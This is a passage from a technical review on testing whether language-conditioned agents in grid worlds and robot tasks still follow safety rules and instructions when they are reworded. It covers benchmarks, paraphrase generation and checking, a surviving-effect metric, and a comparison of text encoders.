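The same baseline did far worse on the held-out combinations. It scored 23.5% when the target was a red square, which had never been a target in training, and 0% when the target lay to the south-west, a direction it never had to walk in during training. On "cautiously", it scored 0% after one training example of the word and 4.6% after 50.

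Some of these problems went away within a year or so. In *Systematic Generalization on gSCAN*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2021) used a Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and let the instruction and the grid each influence how the network processed the other. Their model scored at least 99% on five of the eight tests, including red squares and the random split. It still scored 0% on south-west targets and "cautiously", and it scored 22% on combining "pull" with "while spinning".

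In gSCAN, "cautiously" means looking both ways before each step, which is about as close as these benchmarks come to a safety requirement. Qiu and colleagues found that their agent ended up at the right object in about 98% of the tests of this word but never produced the full correct sequence. A score that only counted whether the agent reached the object would have made it look nearly perfect.

Wu, Ong and colleagues (2021) found in *ReaSCAN* that gSCAN also requires less reading than it seems to. As in the toy grammar, scrambling the words of an instruction loses no information, because each word can play only one role. In the test with "yellow square" as a new combination, the network needed both words to find the target in only 62.7% of the examples, and the colour alone was enough in another 25.2%.

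The ReaSCAN benchmark uses instructions with added clauses, such as one asking for an object in the same row as a blue cylinder. It also places distractors in the grid, which are objects that a network would choose if it misread or ignored part of the instruction. On instructions with two such clauses, the weaker of two networks scored 52.8% with these distractors and 89.8% with randomly chosen objects instead. The better network scored 98.96% on a random split of all instructions, but 22.07% when one clause was nested inside another, a structure missing from its training data.

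The same problem can affect a test of safety rules. If the lava is in a corner where the agent has no reason to go, the agent will obey the rule even if it hasn't read it. A map where the route with the highest reward breaks the rule is the equivalent of a good distractor.

Yang and colleagues built the HazardWorld grid on BabyAI, a platform that Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) introduced in *BabyAI*. BabyAI has 19 levels, which range from walking to an object to carrying out several tasks in order. Agents trained on a million demonstrations per level succeeded in 77% to 100% of the tests, depending on the level. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues point out that the agent doesn't need the instruction at the simplest level, because the room contains only one object.

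BabyAI measures how many examples an agent needs to learn a task, and does not hold out combinations for testing. An agent needed between 148,000 and 193,000 demonstrations to reach 99% success at going to a named object among others in a single room. *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later added a text-only version that describes the agent's surroundings in words.

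A large number of instructions can contain little variation in wording. The BabyAI grammar can produce about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ instructions from about 30 different words. The agent will read "go to the red ball" combined with many other tasks, but never "walk over to the red ball". Qiu and colleagues likewise produced about 32,000 instructions for an additional test from 18 templates.

The results above date from 2017 to 2021 and come from networks trained only on the benchmarks' own data, so they are a poor guide to current language models. But the method has the same limit for any model, because the held-out instructions use only words that occur in training. A network trained only on gSCAN could score perfectly, handling "cautiously" with every verb, and still have no way to interpret "carefully". In the toy grammar, the two word lists pass a test with new combinations of hazard and number but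 fail on "molten rock".

### The case for templates

The benchmark builders kept the language small on purpose. Lake and Baroni made sure that the training data contained every word in the test, so if a network learns "jump" and "walk twice" but fails on "jump twice", the cause can't be an unknown word. A test with synonyms would measure two abilities at once, knowing words and combining them. It would also be unfair to a network trained from scratch, which has had no chance to learn that molten rock is lava.

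Templates also make it easier to control what an instruction means and to diagnose errors. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues chose an artificial language "to fully control the semantics of an instruction". In ReaSCAN, a program generates the grids as well as the instructions, so Wu and colleagues could place distractors that reveal which part of an instruction a network had misunderstood. Free text from crowdworkers would make this much harder.

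This is a good argument for SCAN and its successors, but it doesn't fully justify how researchers have tested agents on templated safety rules. Randomly splitting recordings and sentences doesn't test combinations, which loses the main benefit of a controlled language. These researchers also draw broader conclusions. Dong and colleagues write that their system "effectively comprehends textual constraint and trajectory" and recommend natural language for its flexibility, but a claim about flexible language has to be tested with varied language.

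The controlled test would be easy to add. An experimenter could remove every sentence that combines lava with the limit 3, train on the rest, and then test on the removed sentences. Passing would be evidence that the agent had learned hazards and numbers as separate things. That ability probably helps with rewording too, because a rule that allows water and forbids lava is hard to follow without working out which verb goes with which hazard. But an agent with that ability can still fail on every synonym. Wu and colleagues say their own benchmark is "far from tackling the full complexity of natural language" and suggest adding natural English commands.

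### Measuring how much of a rule's effect survives

An experimenter can find out how far a template score overstates what an agent can do by comparing the agent's violations under four conditions: no rule, the rule in its template wording, a paraphrase of the rule, and a wrong rule. The maps, rewards and starting positions stay the same, and the experimenter always counts violations of the intended rule, even if the agent received another rule or none.

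If $V$ stands for the number of violations, the share of the rule's effect that survives the rewording is

$$S=\frac{V_{\text{none}}-V_{\text{paraphrase}}}{V_{\text{none}}-V_{\text{template}}}$$

Suppose an agent commits 10 violations in 100 episodes with no rule, 2 with the template wording and 6 with a paraphrase. The template wording prevents 8 violations and the paraphrase prevents 4, so the surviving share is 4/8 = 0.5. Half of the rule's effect is lost, even though the agent is still safer than with no rule.

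A share of 1 means that the paraphrase prevents as many violations as the template, and a share of 0 means that it prevents none. The share is negative if the paraphrase leads to more violations than having no rule, which can happen if the agent misreads the rule and detours through lava to avoid water. If the template prevents hardly any violations, the denominator is close to 0 and the measure is useless.

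The share alone can be misleading, so the experimenter also needs the wrong rule and the reward. The three agents below, also invented, show why. Each cell gives violations in 100 episodes and the average reward per episode, out of 6 points.

| Agent | No rule | Template | Paraphrase | Wrong rule | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understands the paraphrase half of the time | 10; 6.0 | 2; 5.0 | 6; 5.5 | 9; 5.2 | 0.5 |
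| Stops moving when the wording is unfamiliar | 10; 6.0 | 2; 5.0 | 0; 0.2 | 9; 5.2 | 1.25 |
| Avoids all hazards whenever it gets any text | 10; 6.0 | 2; 4.5 | 2; 4.5 | 2; 4.5 | 1.0 |

The agent that stops moving has the highest surviving share, and only its reward of 0.2 shows that something is wrong. This can happen in practice. Yang and colleagues warn that large penalties for violations can lead to an agent "refusing to move".

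An agent that avoids every hazard never breaks a rule and earns a decent reward without reading the rules. Testing it with the wrong rule reveals this, because it avoids lava just as well when given a rule about grass as when given one about lava. Robot researchers make a similar comparison with instructions to see how much a robot's success depends on getting the right one. For safety rules, it makes sense to test two wrong rules, one about another hazard and one about the same hazard with a different limit. An agent that knows the hazards but ignores the numbers would pass the first test and fail the second.

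An agent that received a rule in every training episode may react strangely to the empty text in the no-rule condition. To avoid this, the experimenter can include some episodes without a rule in training, or replace the empty text with a template rule about a hazard that is not on the map.

The violation score also depends on whether the experimenter subtracts the limit before or after averaging. Yang and colleagues average the cost over all episodes, then subtract the limit and count any negative result as zero. The agent from the earlier example, which has a limit of 3 and steps on lava six times in half of its episodes, therefore gets zero violations. Subtracting the limit in each episode, with negative results again counted as zero, and then averaging gives 1.5 violations per episode, which is the better basis for comparing wordings.

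An average over many paraphrases can also hide a pattern. The 6 violations in the example might mean that every paraphrase works half as well as the template. They might also mean that half of the paraphrases work as well as the template, with 2 violations each, and the other half don't work at all, with 10 each. One would expect the second result from a lookup that handles any sentence containing "lava" and a digit. The experimenter should therefore report separate results for synonyms, sentences with two hazards, and limits written without a digit.

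Small counts also make the share very uncertain. If violations occur independently, counts of 10, 2 and 6 give a 95% margin of error of about 0.7, so the true share could be anywhere from complete loss to complete survival. With 100 times as many episodes and the same rates, the margin would shrink to about 0.07.

Part of the comparison already exists for templated rules. In Dong and colleagues' version of the grid, an agent that optimised reward alone broke the rule in 88% of episodes and earned 2.55 points on average, while an agent trained with their predicted costs broke it in 28% and earned 2.70. The first agent is only a rough substitute for the no-rule condition, because it was trained separately and isn't the rule-reading agent with its rule removed. Still, if the rule-reading agent broke the rule in 58% of episodes when given paraphrases, about half of the 60-percentage-point difference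 in violations would remain.

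## How reworded rules are made and checked

The surviving share measures comprehension only if the paraphrase permits and forbids exactly what the template rule does. Otherwise an agent can read the new sentence correctly, obey it, and still break the rule that the experimenter is counting. Before anyone can test agents on reworded rules, somebody has to write the rewordings and check what they mean. Neither job is easy with a rule like this one, which has a number, an exception and a time order:

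> After stepping on grass, do not enter water more than 2 times unless you have the key.

Suppose the benchmark's program assigns a cost of 1 to each step onto water if the agent has already stepped on grass and does not have the key. Everything else costs 0, and the cost limit is 2. The English sentence is less exact, so a reader could think that steps onto water before the grass also count, or that crossing three neighbouring water tiles counts only once. A rewording can therefore be faithful to the sentence but not match the program.

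### Rewording by machine

Synonym substitution replaces individual words but keeps the sentence structure. The replacements come from a word list or from a language model told to make minimal edits. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, used a language model to reword instructions for a simulated robot arm. In one example, "pick up" became "retrieve", and "place it on the plate" became "settle it onto the plate". They scored the similarity between the embeddings of the original and reworded sentences, where 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction. Synonym substitution averaged 0.95, making it the mildest of the five kinds of rewording they tried.

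Errors in synonym substitution come from words that are only near-synonyms. Weng and colleagues, who reworded safety policies rather than instructions, start from the clause "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization." Their synonym version is "The agent is prohibited from disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent." They treat this as preserving the meaning, but authorization and consent differ. A court can authorize a disclosure without the consent of the person concerned, which the original permits and the rewrite forbids.

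Syntactic change keeps most of the words but rearranges them, for example by turning an active sentence into a passive one or moving a clause to the front. It usually takes the sentence further from the original than synonyms do. Li and colleagues' structural rewrites averaged 0.86, and one turned the request to put a bowl on a plate into a remark that "its new spot is on the plate".

The main risk is attaching a phrase to the wrong part of the sentence. Moving an exception can also add a permission that the original rule didn't give. In Weng and colleagues' example, the reworded rule opens with the exception and calls sharing "acceptable" once someone has verified the authorization. The original clause just doesn't forbid such sharing. If another clause does forbid it, perhaps because the sharing is part of a fraud, the original policy is consistent, but the reworded one seems to contradict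 itself.

Back-translation sends a sentence into another language and back, usually with a translation program in both directions. It is practical for very large collections. *PARAPHRASUS* (Michail, Clematide and Opitz, 2024), which presents a benchmark for models that detect paraphrases, mentions an earlier project that made 50 million sentence pairs this way. It also describes PAWS, a collection of difficult pairs made by swapping words and by back-translation. People then checked the pairs for fluency and meaning, so the makers of PAWS evidently did not trust back-translation by itself.

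Back-translation gives little control over how much the wording changes. A good translation system may return the sentence almost unchanged, and a bad one may return something odd. Errors are likely where the two languages don't make the same distinctions. German uses "bis" for both "until" and "by", so "do not enter the water until noon" could come back as "do not enter the water by noon". "Must not" also looks like the German "muss nicht", which means "does not have to". Current systems usually get both right, but anyone who back-translates thousands of rules still has to check for errors.

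A language model can also write whole new sentences from a description of the desired style. For each of 40 robot tasks, Li and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 for ten candidates of each of five kinds: free rephrasings, synonym substitutions, structural rewrites, sentences with typing errors, and conversational requests. They told the model to preserve every object, colour, position and goal, to add nothing, and to leave vague wording vague. Free rephrasings averaged 0.91 on the embedding scale, and conversational requests averaged 0.81. Generating all the candidates cost $3.22.

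This method gives the most variety for the least money, but the model can add or lose details while making a sentence sound natural. In one conversational request, the bowl was "wedged" between the plate and a small dish, where the original only had "between". Some sentences that were supposed to contain only typing errors also had new wording.

Li and colleagues kept seven candidates per task and kind, picking sentences whose embeddings were far apart. This makes the test varied, but it may also favour faulty paraphrases, because a change in meaning can also move an embedding.

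### Rewording by people

The best-known procedure for collecting human rewordings is Overnight, from *Building a Semantic Parser Overnight* (Wang, Berant and Liang, 2015). A semantic parser translates questions into database queries, so the text is neither rules nor instructions, but like a templated benchmark, the procedure starts from generated sentences. A small grammar produces each query with a clumsy English version, such as "article that has the largest publication date". Crowdworkers then reword this naturally, for example as "what is the newest published article?" The original query serves as the label for each rewording, so nobody has to write labels by hand.

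Wang, Berant and Liang had ten workers reword each sentence, at an average of 28 seconds per rewording. The workers gave 18,032 responses across seven subject areas, from basketball statistics to restaurants, and 12,602 examples remained after cleaning. The researchers deleted any wording that turned up for two different queries, because a reader could not know which query was meant. This check takes little effort and would work equally well for rules. They then read 20 examples from each area and found that 17% were inaccurate.

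People asked to reword a clumsy sentence mostly shorten it. "Parent of alice whose gender is female" becomes "mother of alice", which loses nothing. But some of the shorter versions that Wang, Berant and Liang list as typical would be wrong in a rule. "That allows cats and that allows dogs" becomes "that allows pets". Someone searching for a flat may not mind the change, but it would make a rule that forbids only cats and dogs forbid goldfish too. In another example, a meeting that begins at 3pm and ends at 5pm becomes "meetings between 3pm and 5pm", which also covers a meeting from 3:30 to 4.

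Human rewordings can also stay too close to the original sentence. Herzig and Berant (2019) repeated the Overnight procedure in *Don't paraphrase, detect! Rapid and Effective Data Collection for Semantic Parsing* and compared the results with questions that people had asked in their own words. For one question, the grammar produced "river that traverses california and that has the largest length". A worker reworded this as "What river that traverses California has the largest length?" The natural question was "What is the longest river in California?"

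To measure the effect, Herzig and Berant took the queries behind the natural questions, generated the clumsy sentence for each, and told 12 graduate students in language processing to reword these sentences so that they differed significantly from the originals. After correcting typos, they trained one parser on the natural questions and another on the rewordings, and tested both on natural questions. The parser trained on natural questions was 86.3% accurate on geography questions and 83.4% on questions about scientific papers, while the one trained on rewordings scored 77.7% and 73.5%. The queries were the same, so these losses of 8.6 and 9.9 points came from the language alone. With older, weaker word embeddings, the loss was 11 to 13 points.

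This suggests that crowd paraphrases of a template are too easy a test for agents. If the paraphrases keep the template's vocabulary and order, an agent may handle most of them and still fail on a sentence that someone wrote without seeing the template. The HazardWorld workers' task was between paraphrasing a template and writing without one, since they saw the hazard's name but not a finished rule.

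Herzig and Berant's remedy is to collect natural questions first. A model then finds the grammar's closest sentences for each question, and a worker picks the one that matches. This labelled 89% of the questions, and a parser trained on them reached 70.6% on average, compared with 51.3% for the full Overnight procedure and 84.9% for a parser trained on the original labelled questions. Sentences from real safety manuals could be matched to a benchmark's rules in the same way, but few manuals will cover rules specific to a simulated world, such as those about lava tiles.

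The last method is to show people a scene instead of a sentence to reword. For *Unnatural Language Processing*, workers watched videos of agents carrying out tasks in BabyAI and wrote instructions that would make a robot do the same, without seeing BabyAI's own command. This produced about 5,000 instructions, some worded very differently from the template. For BabyAI's command "put a yellow box next to a gray door", one worker wrote "drive around and put the yellow block beside the top door".

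Both sentences fit that video, but they are not paraphrases. On another map the top door might be red, and if there were two gray doors, either would satisfy the template. An experimenter who uses such an instruction has to keep it with the map it came from.

Rules are harder to collect this way, because a video of an agent staying out of the water doesn't show that water is forbidden. The experimenter could sound an alarm at each violation, but the sample rule would need at least three videos. In the first, the agent steps on grass and then onto water three times, and the alarm sounds at the third step. In the second it skips the grass, in the third it has the key, and no alarm sounds in either. A worker who saw only the first video would probably write a rule with no exception and no time order.

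### The sample rule in six rewordings

The table takes the sample rule through each method. All the sentences are invented, and italics mark the words that change the meaning.

| Method | Same meaning | Changed meaning | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym substitution | After walking on grass, do not step into water more than twice unless you hold the key. | After stepping on grass, *avoid* entering water more than 2 times unless you have the key. | The ban has become advice. |
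| Syntactic change | Unless you have the key, water must not be entered more than 2 times after grass has been stepped on. | Do not enter water more than 2 times unless you have the key *after stepping on grass*. | The limit now also applies before the agent reaches the grass. |
| Back-translation | Once you have stepped on grass, do not go into water more than twice, unless you have the key. | After stepping on grass, you *do not have to* enter water more than 2 times unless you have the key. | Nothing is forbidden any more. |
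| Language model | Once you've been on grass, two steps onto water is your limit, unless you've got the key. | Once you've been on grass, you get *two trips* into water, unless you've got the key. | One trip can cross several water tiles, and each of them counts. |
| Human rewriting | If you've walked on grass, you can only step in water twice unless you have the key. | After grass, *no water* without the key. | The limit has dropped from 2 to 0. |
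| Fresh wording from a scene | If you've been on the grass and haven't got the key, don't step in the water a third time. | Stay out of *the pond on the left* once you've stepped in it twice. | The rule has lost the grass and the key, and covers only one pond. |

The errors go in both directions. "Avoid" and "do not have to" loosen the rule, while "no water" tightens it.

### Why rules are more fragile than instructions

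When an instruction is carelessly reworded, the agent can often work out what was meant from the scene, for instance when there is only one ball to fetch. It can't do this with a rule, because nothing about a water tile shows that the third step onto it is forbidden.

Negation is the most obvious weak point, since losing one word turns a prohibition into a permission or even an order. Most paraphrase research provides little evidence on this, because ordinary questions and requests contain few negations. In Herzig and Berant's geography data, 1% of the natural questions involved negation, compared with 55% of the questions generated from the grammar. A method that works well on natural questions has therefore hardly been tested on prohibitions.

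Negation also has a scope, the part of the sentence it applies to. "Do not enter water or grass" forbids entering either one, but "Do not enter water and grass" could mean the same or could forbid only entering both, which would allow an agent to enter just the water. Replacing "or" with "and" can therefore change this rule, even though it would be harmless in many instructions.

"Unless you have the key" means "if you do not have the key". Someone who replaces "unless" with "if" and forgets to add "not" reverses the rule, so that it restricts the agents the exception was supposed to free. Replacing "unless" with "until" preserves the behaviour only in worlds where an agent can't lose the key. If an agent picks up the key and then puts it down, "Do not enter water unless you have the key" applies again, while "Do not enter water until you have the key" has ended permanently.

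Different wordings of a limit can differ in whether they include the endpoint. "At most 2 times", "no more than 2 times" and "up to 2 times" all allow a second step onto water, but "fewer than 2 times" does not. "Stay within 2 steps of the wall" allows a distance of exactly 2, and "keep 2 steps away from lava" normally does too, although a cautious reader might want 3. People would seldom notice these one-step differences in conversation, but in a benchmark with limits between 0 and 5, a one-step difference makes it a different rule.

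Instructions such as "bring at least two cups" can have the same problems. But instructions can be written without negations, exceptions or limits, while a useful safety rule often needs two or three of these at once.

### How researchers check equivalence

The check that takes the least compute is to embed the original rule and its rewording and discard the pair if their similarity is below a threshold. Li and colleagues set the threshold at 0.55 and also had a language model judge the candidates. Of the 118 candidates that failed, the model rejected 115 and the threshold excluded 3.

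A higher threshold wouldn't have solved the problem. In one faulty candidate, an instruction to place an object carefully became an instruction to drop it. Its similarity was 0.93, well above the 0.81 average of the conversational requests, so a threshold of 0.9 would have kept this error and removed many good paraphrases. *Unnatural Language Processing* describes the same weakness. For a request about a red ball and a yellow door, comparing whole-sentence embeddings did not always rank the right candidate above one with the colours swapped. Comparing the noun phrases one by one as well helped slightly.

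A judging model can catch more if it is given a strict enough definition of equivalence. Li and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5, which saw only the original instruction and the candidate. They told it to accept a candidate only if a competent robot would have to do exactly the same thing in every situation, and to reject any that settled something the original had left open or added a constraint, such as which hand to use. Depending on the kind of rewording, 91% to 98% of candidates passed both checks.

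Changing one phrase in the question can change how strict a judging model is. Michail and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, on pairs of general sentences. When they asked whether two sentences were "paraphrases", it wrongly accepted 9.3% of the pairs with different meanings and wrongly rejected 11.8% of the true paraphrases. When they asked whether the sentences were "semantically equivalent", it wrongly accepted 1.2% and wrongly rejected 41.0%. Under every version of the question, it rejected "The disaster saddened the girl" as a paraphrase of "The girl was saddened by the disaster". It also accepted a pair in which one sentence denied that the threat came from sleeper cells and the other called sleeper cells the only significant threat. Current models are much better, but mistakes like these, over a passive and a negation, matter for rules.

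The automatic checks are also not good enough to replace human checking. In Li and colleagues' study, one author read 240 paraphrases that had passed both automatic checks and been given to the robots as instructions, without knowing which kind of rewording each one was. The author judged whether a robot that did exactly what the original said would also have done exactly what the paraphrase said. For 78 of the 240 (32%), it would not have.

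That figure depends heavily on one strict reader, who knew the study's hypotheses and did not record reasons. On one set of ten tasks, the reader had rejected the paraphrases used in about 20% of the robot's trials with synonym substitutions, about 43% of those with free rephrasings, and about 36% of those with typing errors. The last share is a sign of the reader's strictness, because typing errors should mostly have left the meaning unchanged. A second reader might have reached quite a different total. When Michail and colleagues had two people label 338 pairs of very similar sentences, the two disagreed on 56, and 13 of those remained unresolved even after discussion.

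Weng and colleagues asked for more than a single yes or no. Three annotators compared each rewritten safety policy with the original on six points:

| Point | Question for the annotator | In the sample rule |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Is it still "must", "should" or "may"? | "Do not" must not become "avoid". |
| Scope | Does it cover the same behaviour? | Steps onto water after grass |
| Exceptions | Do the same exceptions apply in the same cases? | Having the key |
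| Burden of proof | Does the same party have to justify itself? | Whether the agent has to show that it has the key |
| Default | Is the verdict the same when the facts are unclear? | What happens if nobody saw whether it stepped on grass |
| Threshold | Does it take the same severity to count as unsafe? | The third step |

The right-hand column applies the six points to the sample rule. Three annotators rated each point "preserved", "weakened" or "broken" before giving an overall verdict, so that a first impression would not affect these ratings. A rewrite passed only if all three chose "preserved" for every point. A language model produced the rewrites, which were synonym substitutions, syntactic changes and moved exceptions. Of these, 97% passed on the first attempt, and the model rewrote the others until they passed.

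This is the most careful check in the studies here, but a 97% pass rate is surprisingly high for a test that needs 18 favourable ratings out of 18. The same annotators rated rewrites meant to change the meaning, for example by weakening "must not" to "should avoid", and 30% of those passed on all six points. Either the model had failed to change the meaning or the annotators had missed the change. If they missed some deliberate changes, they may have missed accidental ones too, such as "consent" for "authorization". None of the six points separately covers time order or endpoints, so an annotator would have to notice changes to those under scope and threshold.

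The share of faulty rewrites was 3% for policies and 32% for instructions. These figures aren't comparable because the texts, rewriting methods, questions and readers were all different, so they don't show that rules are easier to reword than instructions.

In a grid world, the experimenter can check a rewording more directly by giving a person only the reworded rule and asking which of eight short episodes break it. The episodes vary in whether the agent has stepped on grass first, whether it has the key, and whether it steps onto water two or three times. Only one episode breaks the sample rule, the one where the agent has stepped on grass, has no key, and steps onto water three times. A reader of "After grass, no water without the key" would also mark the otherwise identical episode with two steps, which exposes the error. The eight episodes would catch four of the six faulty sentences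 in the table. They would catch "two trips" only if the three steps were on neighbouring tiles. They might miss "avoid", because a reader can recognize the forbidden behaviour without knowing how strictly it is forbidden, so the experimenter would need to ask about strictness separately.

### What a faulty paraphrase does to the result

The measured drop in performance is an average over valid and faulty paraphrases. If $q$ is the share of trials with a faulty paraphrase, then

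$$D_{\text{measured}}=(1-q)\,D_{\text{valid}}+q\,D_{\text{faulty}}$$

Faulty paraphrases of instructions tend to make the drop in performance look too large. If a paraphrase changes an instruction's meaning, a robot that follows it correctly does the wrong task, and the experimenter records a failure.

Li and colleagues recalculated their results with only the paraphrases that their reader had accepted. One of their robot policies was OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model, which maps camera images and an instruction to movements. On a set of tasks where only the instruction tells the robot what to do, rewording had lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 36.8 percentage points. The drop was 31.8 points with the valid paraphrases alone and 55.8 with the faulty ones. Faulty paraphrases made up 21% of the trials and added 5 points to the overall drop, at least some of which probably came from trials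 where the robot did what the faulty paraphrase said.

Elsewhere the correction was smaller or increased the drop. On the tasks where the robot had to pick the correct bowl of two, the drop from free rephrasings shrank from 38.0 to 35.7 points, but the drop from synonym substitutions grew from 14.8 to 16.9. Every recalculated figure stayed within the 95% interval of the original, so the main finding about instructions still holds even though a third of the paraphrases may have been faulty. But the intervals are wide, often 7 points in each direction, and as Li and colleagues point out, staying within them does not prove that the faulty paraphrases had no effect.

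With rules, the error can go in either direction. In the earlier example, an agent commits 10 violations in 100 episodes with no rule and 2 with the template wording. Suppose it understands every sentence perfectly, so it also commits 2 with any valid paraphrase. If 32% of the paraphrases are so loose that they forbid nothing, the agent commits 10 violations with those, and the average is 0.68 × 2 + 0.32 × 10 = 4.56. The surviving share of the rule's effect is then (10 − 4.56)/8 = 0.68, so about a third of the effect appears to be lost even though the agent understands every sentence.

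If the same 32% are too strict instead, for example because they forbid water altogether, the agent commits no violations with them. The average falls to 1.36 and the surviving share rises to 1.08, as if the agent understood paraphrases better than the sentences it trained on. Its reward would probably fall, but nothing else would reveal the error to the experimenter. A mixture of loose and strict errors could cancel out and leave a share close to 1, regardless of what the agent had understood.

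Discarding the faulty paraphrases removes this bias but wastes useful material. A faulty paraphrase can serve as a near-miss rule if the experimenter writes a cost function that matches its actual meaning. An agent that reads "After grass, no water without the key" should then stay out of the water completely, and an agent that takes two steps has missed the difference.

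## Pretrained encoders and encoders trained from scratch

An agent can follow an accurate paraphrase of a rule only if its encoder turns the new words into a representation the policy can use. For example, an agent trained on the toy grammar has never encountered the words "molten" and "rock", so its response to them depends largely on the text its encoder was trained on.

### What an encoder can know about a new word

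The simplest from-scratch encoder stores one list of numbers, or vector, for each word. The vectors start out random, and training adjusts only those for words in the training sentences. "Molten" isn't in those sentences, so the encoder either keeps its random vector or replaces the word with a general marker for unknown words, and in both cases it has learned no connection between "molten rock" and "lava".

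Other encoders split words into smaller pieces. BERT, for example, uses a WordPiece vocabulary of about 30,000 pieces. Splitting helps with typing errors and unfamiliar word endings, because part of the word may still be recognisable, but it doesn't help when "lava" is reworded as "molten rock", because the two have no pieces in common.

A pretrained encoder has been trained on plenty of text about volcanoes, so it gives "lava" and "molten rock" similar vectors, just as it does "spider" and "scorpion". The policy has only learned how to respond to the vector for "lava", but it will probably respond in much the same way to a vector close to it.

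Pretrained vectors can be context-free or contextual. A word's context-free vector is the same in every sentence, so "rock" has the same vector in a sentence about volcanoes as in one about concerts. A contextual encoder such as BERT adjusts each word's vector to the words around it, so the vector for "rock" after "molten" is closer to the one for "lava".

### POLCO, a rule reader trained from scratch

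Yang and colleagues built a rule-reading agent for HazardWorld called POLCO (Policy Optimization with Language Constraints). Its encoder is an LSTM trained from scratch. An LSTM is a network that processes a sentence one word at a time and updates a list of numbers after each word. POLCO's encoder reduces each rule to five numbers.

In the grid, the agent sees 7 × 7 cells, each described by three numbers. The constraint interpreter attaches the five rule numbers to every cell, producing a block of 7 × 7 × 8 numbers. Further layers turn this block into the map of forbidden tiles, called a mask. Another LSTM of the same design predicts the limit. For sequential rules, the interpreter also stores information about where the agent has been.

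Yang and colleagues trained the interpreter first, on episodes in which the agent moved at random and a program supplied the correct masks and limits. They then trained the policy, using the interpreter's predictions as costs. In the main test, the policy kept learning to earn the new rewards, but the interpreter stayed fixed and had to interpret rules it had never received.

To learn the limits, the interpreter minimises the average squared error

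$$\mathbb{E}\big[(h_C(x)-\hat h_C(x))^2\big]$$

where $h_C(x)$ is the correct limit for rule $x$ and $\hat h_C(x)$ is the predicted one. This could have an awkward effect on unfamiliar wording. If the network can't tell whether a limit is 0 or 5, and both are equally likely, its best prediction is 2.5. The policy receives the prediction rounded down, so the agent could treat a total ban as permission for two steps.

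Yang and colleagues report how the whole agent behaved on unseen rules, but not how often the interpreter predicted the mask or the limit correctly. POLCO earned up to 11 times as much reward as the agents they compared it with, and those agents committed up to 1.8 times as many violations. The main comparison agent passed five numbers from an LSTM straight to its policy, without a mask or a limit. Both agents used encoders of about the same size, trained from scratch, so POLCO's advantage came from predicting masks and limits, not from a better encoder.

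The main test changed the rewards along with the rule texts, but Yang and colleagues also ran a test with the training rewards and unseen rules. POLCO again had the fewest violations at the different limits. A from-scratch encoder can therefore handle at least some new human wording if it was trained on hundreds of varied human sentences. Lou and colleagues overstate the problem when they say this kind of model cannot handle free-form or new rules.

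### From template commands to human instructions

An encoder trained from scratch on a single sentence pattern does much worse. Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020), in *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*, trained agents on template commands and then tested them on commands that people had typed. The experiment missing for safety rules would be similar, but with rules in place of instructions.

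The agents acted in a simulated 3D room. In the "find" task, they got a command such as "Find a pillow" and had to lift the right one of two objects, so guessing would succeed half the time. There were 80 kinds of object. In the "put" task, they got a command such as "Put a mug on the tray" and had to choose one of three objects and put it on either a bed or a tray, so guessing would succeed one time in six. Training took about 7 million episodes for the find task and 30 million for the put task.

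For one set of tests, Hill and colleagues replaced nouns in the commands with synonyms. For another, they collected commands from people who never saw the template. In the find task, 40 people each looked at single objects in a room and typed what they saw. They used 557 different words, compared with 82 in the templates. In the put task, people looked at a red object and a white bed or tray and, without mentioning colours, told an imaginary helper to put the object on the bed or tray. They used 180 different words, compared with 19 in the templates, and wrote commands such as "place mug in the basket" and "Keep the cup in atub".

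The agents differed mainly in their encoders. Some encoders were trained from scratch, and others used BERT with its weights frozen during training. The "averaged" encoders take the mean of the command's word vectors, while the others combine the vectors in an extra trained layer. In two cases, that layer also receives what the agent sees. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Encoder | Find: template | Find: synonym | Find: human | Put: template | Put: object synonym | Put: place synonym | Put: both synonyms | Put: human |
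|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 50 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Random vectors, averaged | 86 | 49 | 48 | 99 | 59 | 22 | 15 | 39 |
| From scratch, whole words | 91 | 58 | 61 | 99 | 48 | 9 | 3 | 36 |
| From scratch, word pieces | 89 | 57 | 66 | 98 | 30 | 24 | 10 | 42 |
| From scratch, whole words, typing noise | 86 | 62 | 70 | 97 | 61 | 27 | 17 | 45 |
| From scratch, word pieces, typing noise | 86 | 64 | 69 | 97 | 36 | 36 | 13 | 56 |
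| Pretrained context-free vectors, extra layer | 89 | 62 | 64 | 99 | 57 | 47 | 36 | 55 |
| BERT, averaged | 93 | 77 | 76 | 99 | 94 | 74 | 57 | 49 |
| BERT, extra layer | 91 | 70 | 70 | 99 | 96 | 69 | 56 | 54 |
| BERT, extra layer with vision | 88 | 68 | 67 | 99 | 93 | 67 | 47 | 43 |
| BERT, extra layer with vision, typing noise | 89 | 74 | 73 | 98 | 88 | 79 | 70 | 70 |
| People | – | – | 75 | – | – | – | – | 69 |

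The put agents' success rates ranged from 97% to 99% on template commands and from 3% to 70% on commands with synonyms for both nouns, so testing only on template commands would have revealed almost none of the differences between the agents.

We can compare how much of each agent's ability survived by subtracting the success rate of guessing, much as the surviving share for rules subtracts the violations that occur with no rule. In the find task with synonyms, the averaged BERT agent kept (77 − 50)/(93 − 50), or 63%, of its lead over guessing. The two from-scratch agents without typing noise kept just under 20%.

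An unfamiliar word can also keep the agent from acting on the familiar ones. If only the word for the destination were unfamiliar, an agent that picked up the right object and chose between the bed and the tray at random would succeed half of the time. The whole-word agent succeeded only 9% of the time. If the same thing happens with rules, a new verb in a rule about lava could keep the agent from responding to the word "lava".

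Hill and colleagues conclude that context-free vectors can handle synonyms for single words but not reworded phrases. These vectors put "cup" near "mug", so swapping the two changes the input only slightly. But the layer that combines the vectors has learned only from template sentences, so its output becomes hard to predict when several words change at once. BERT learned how to combine words by training on ordinary text.

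This explanation is plausible, but the results only partly support it, because context-free vectors didn't handle even single synonyms very well. On find commands with synonyms, they scored 62%, only a little above the from-scratch encoders. On put commands with a synonym for the object, they scored 57%, while random vectors scored 59%. BERT's lead over context-free vectors in the put task was larger with one synonym than with two, at least for the averaged version.

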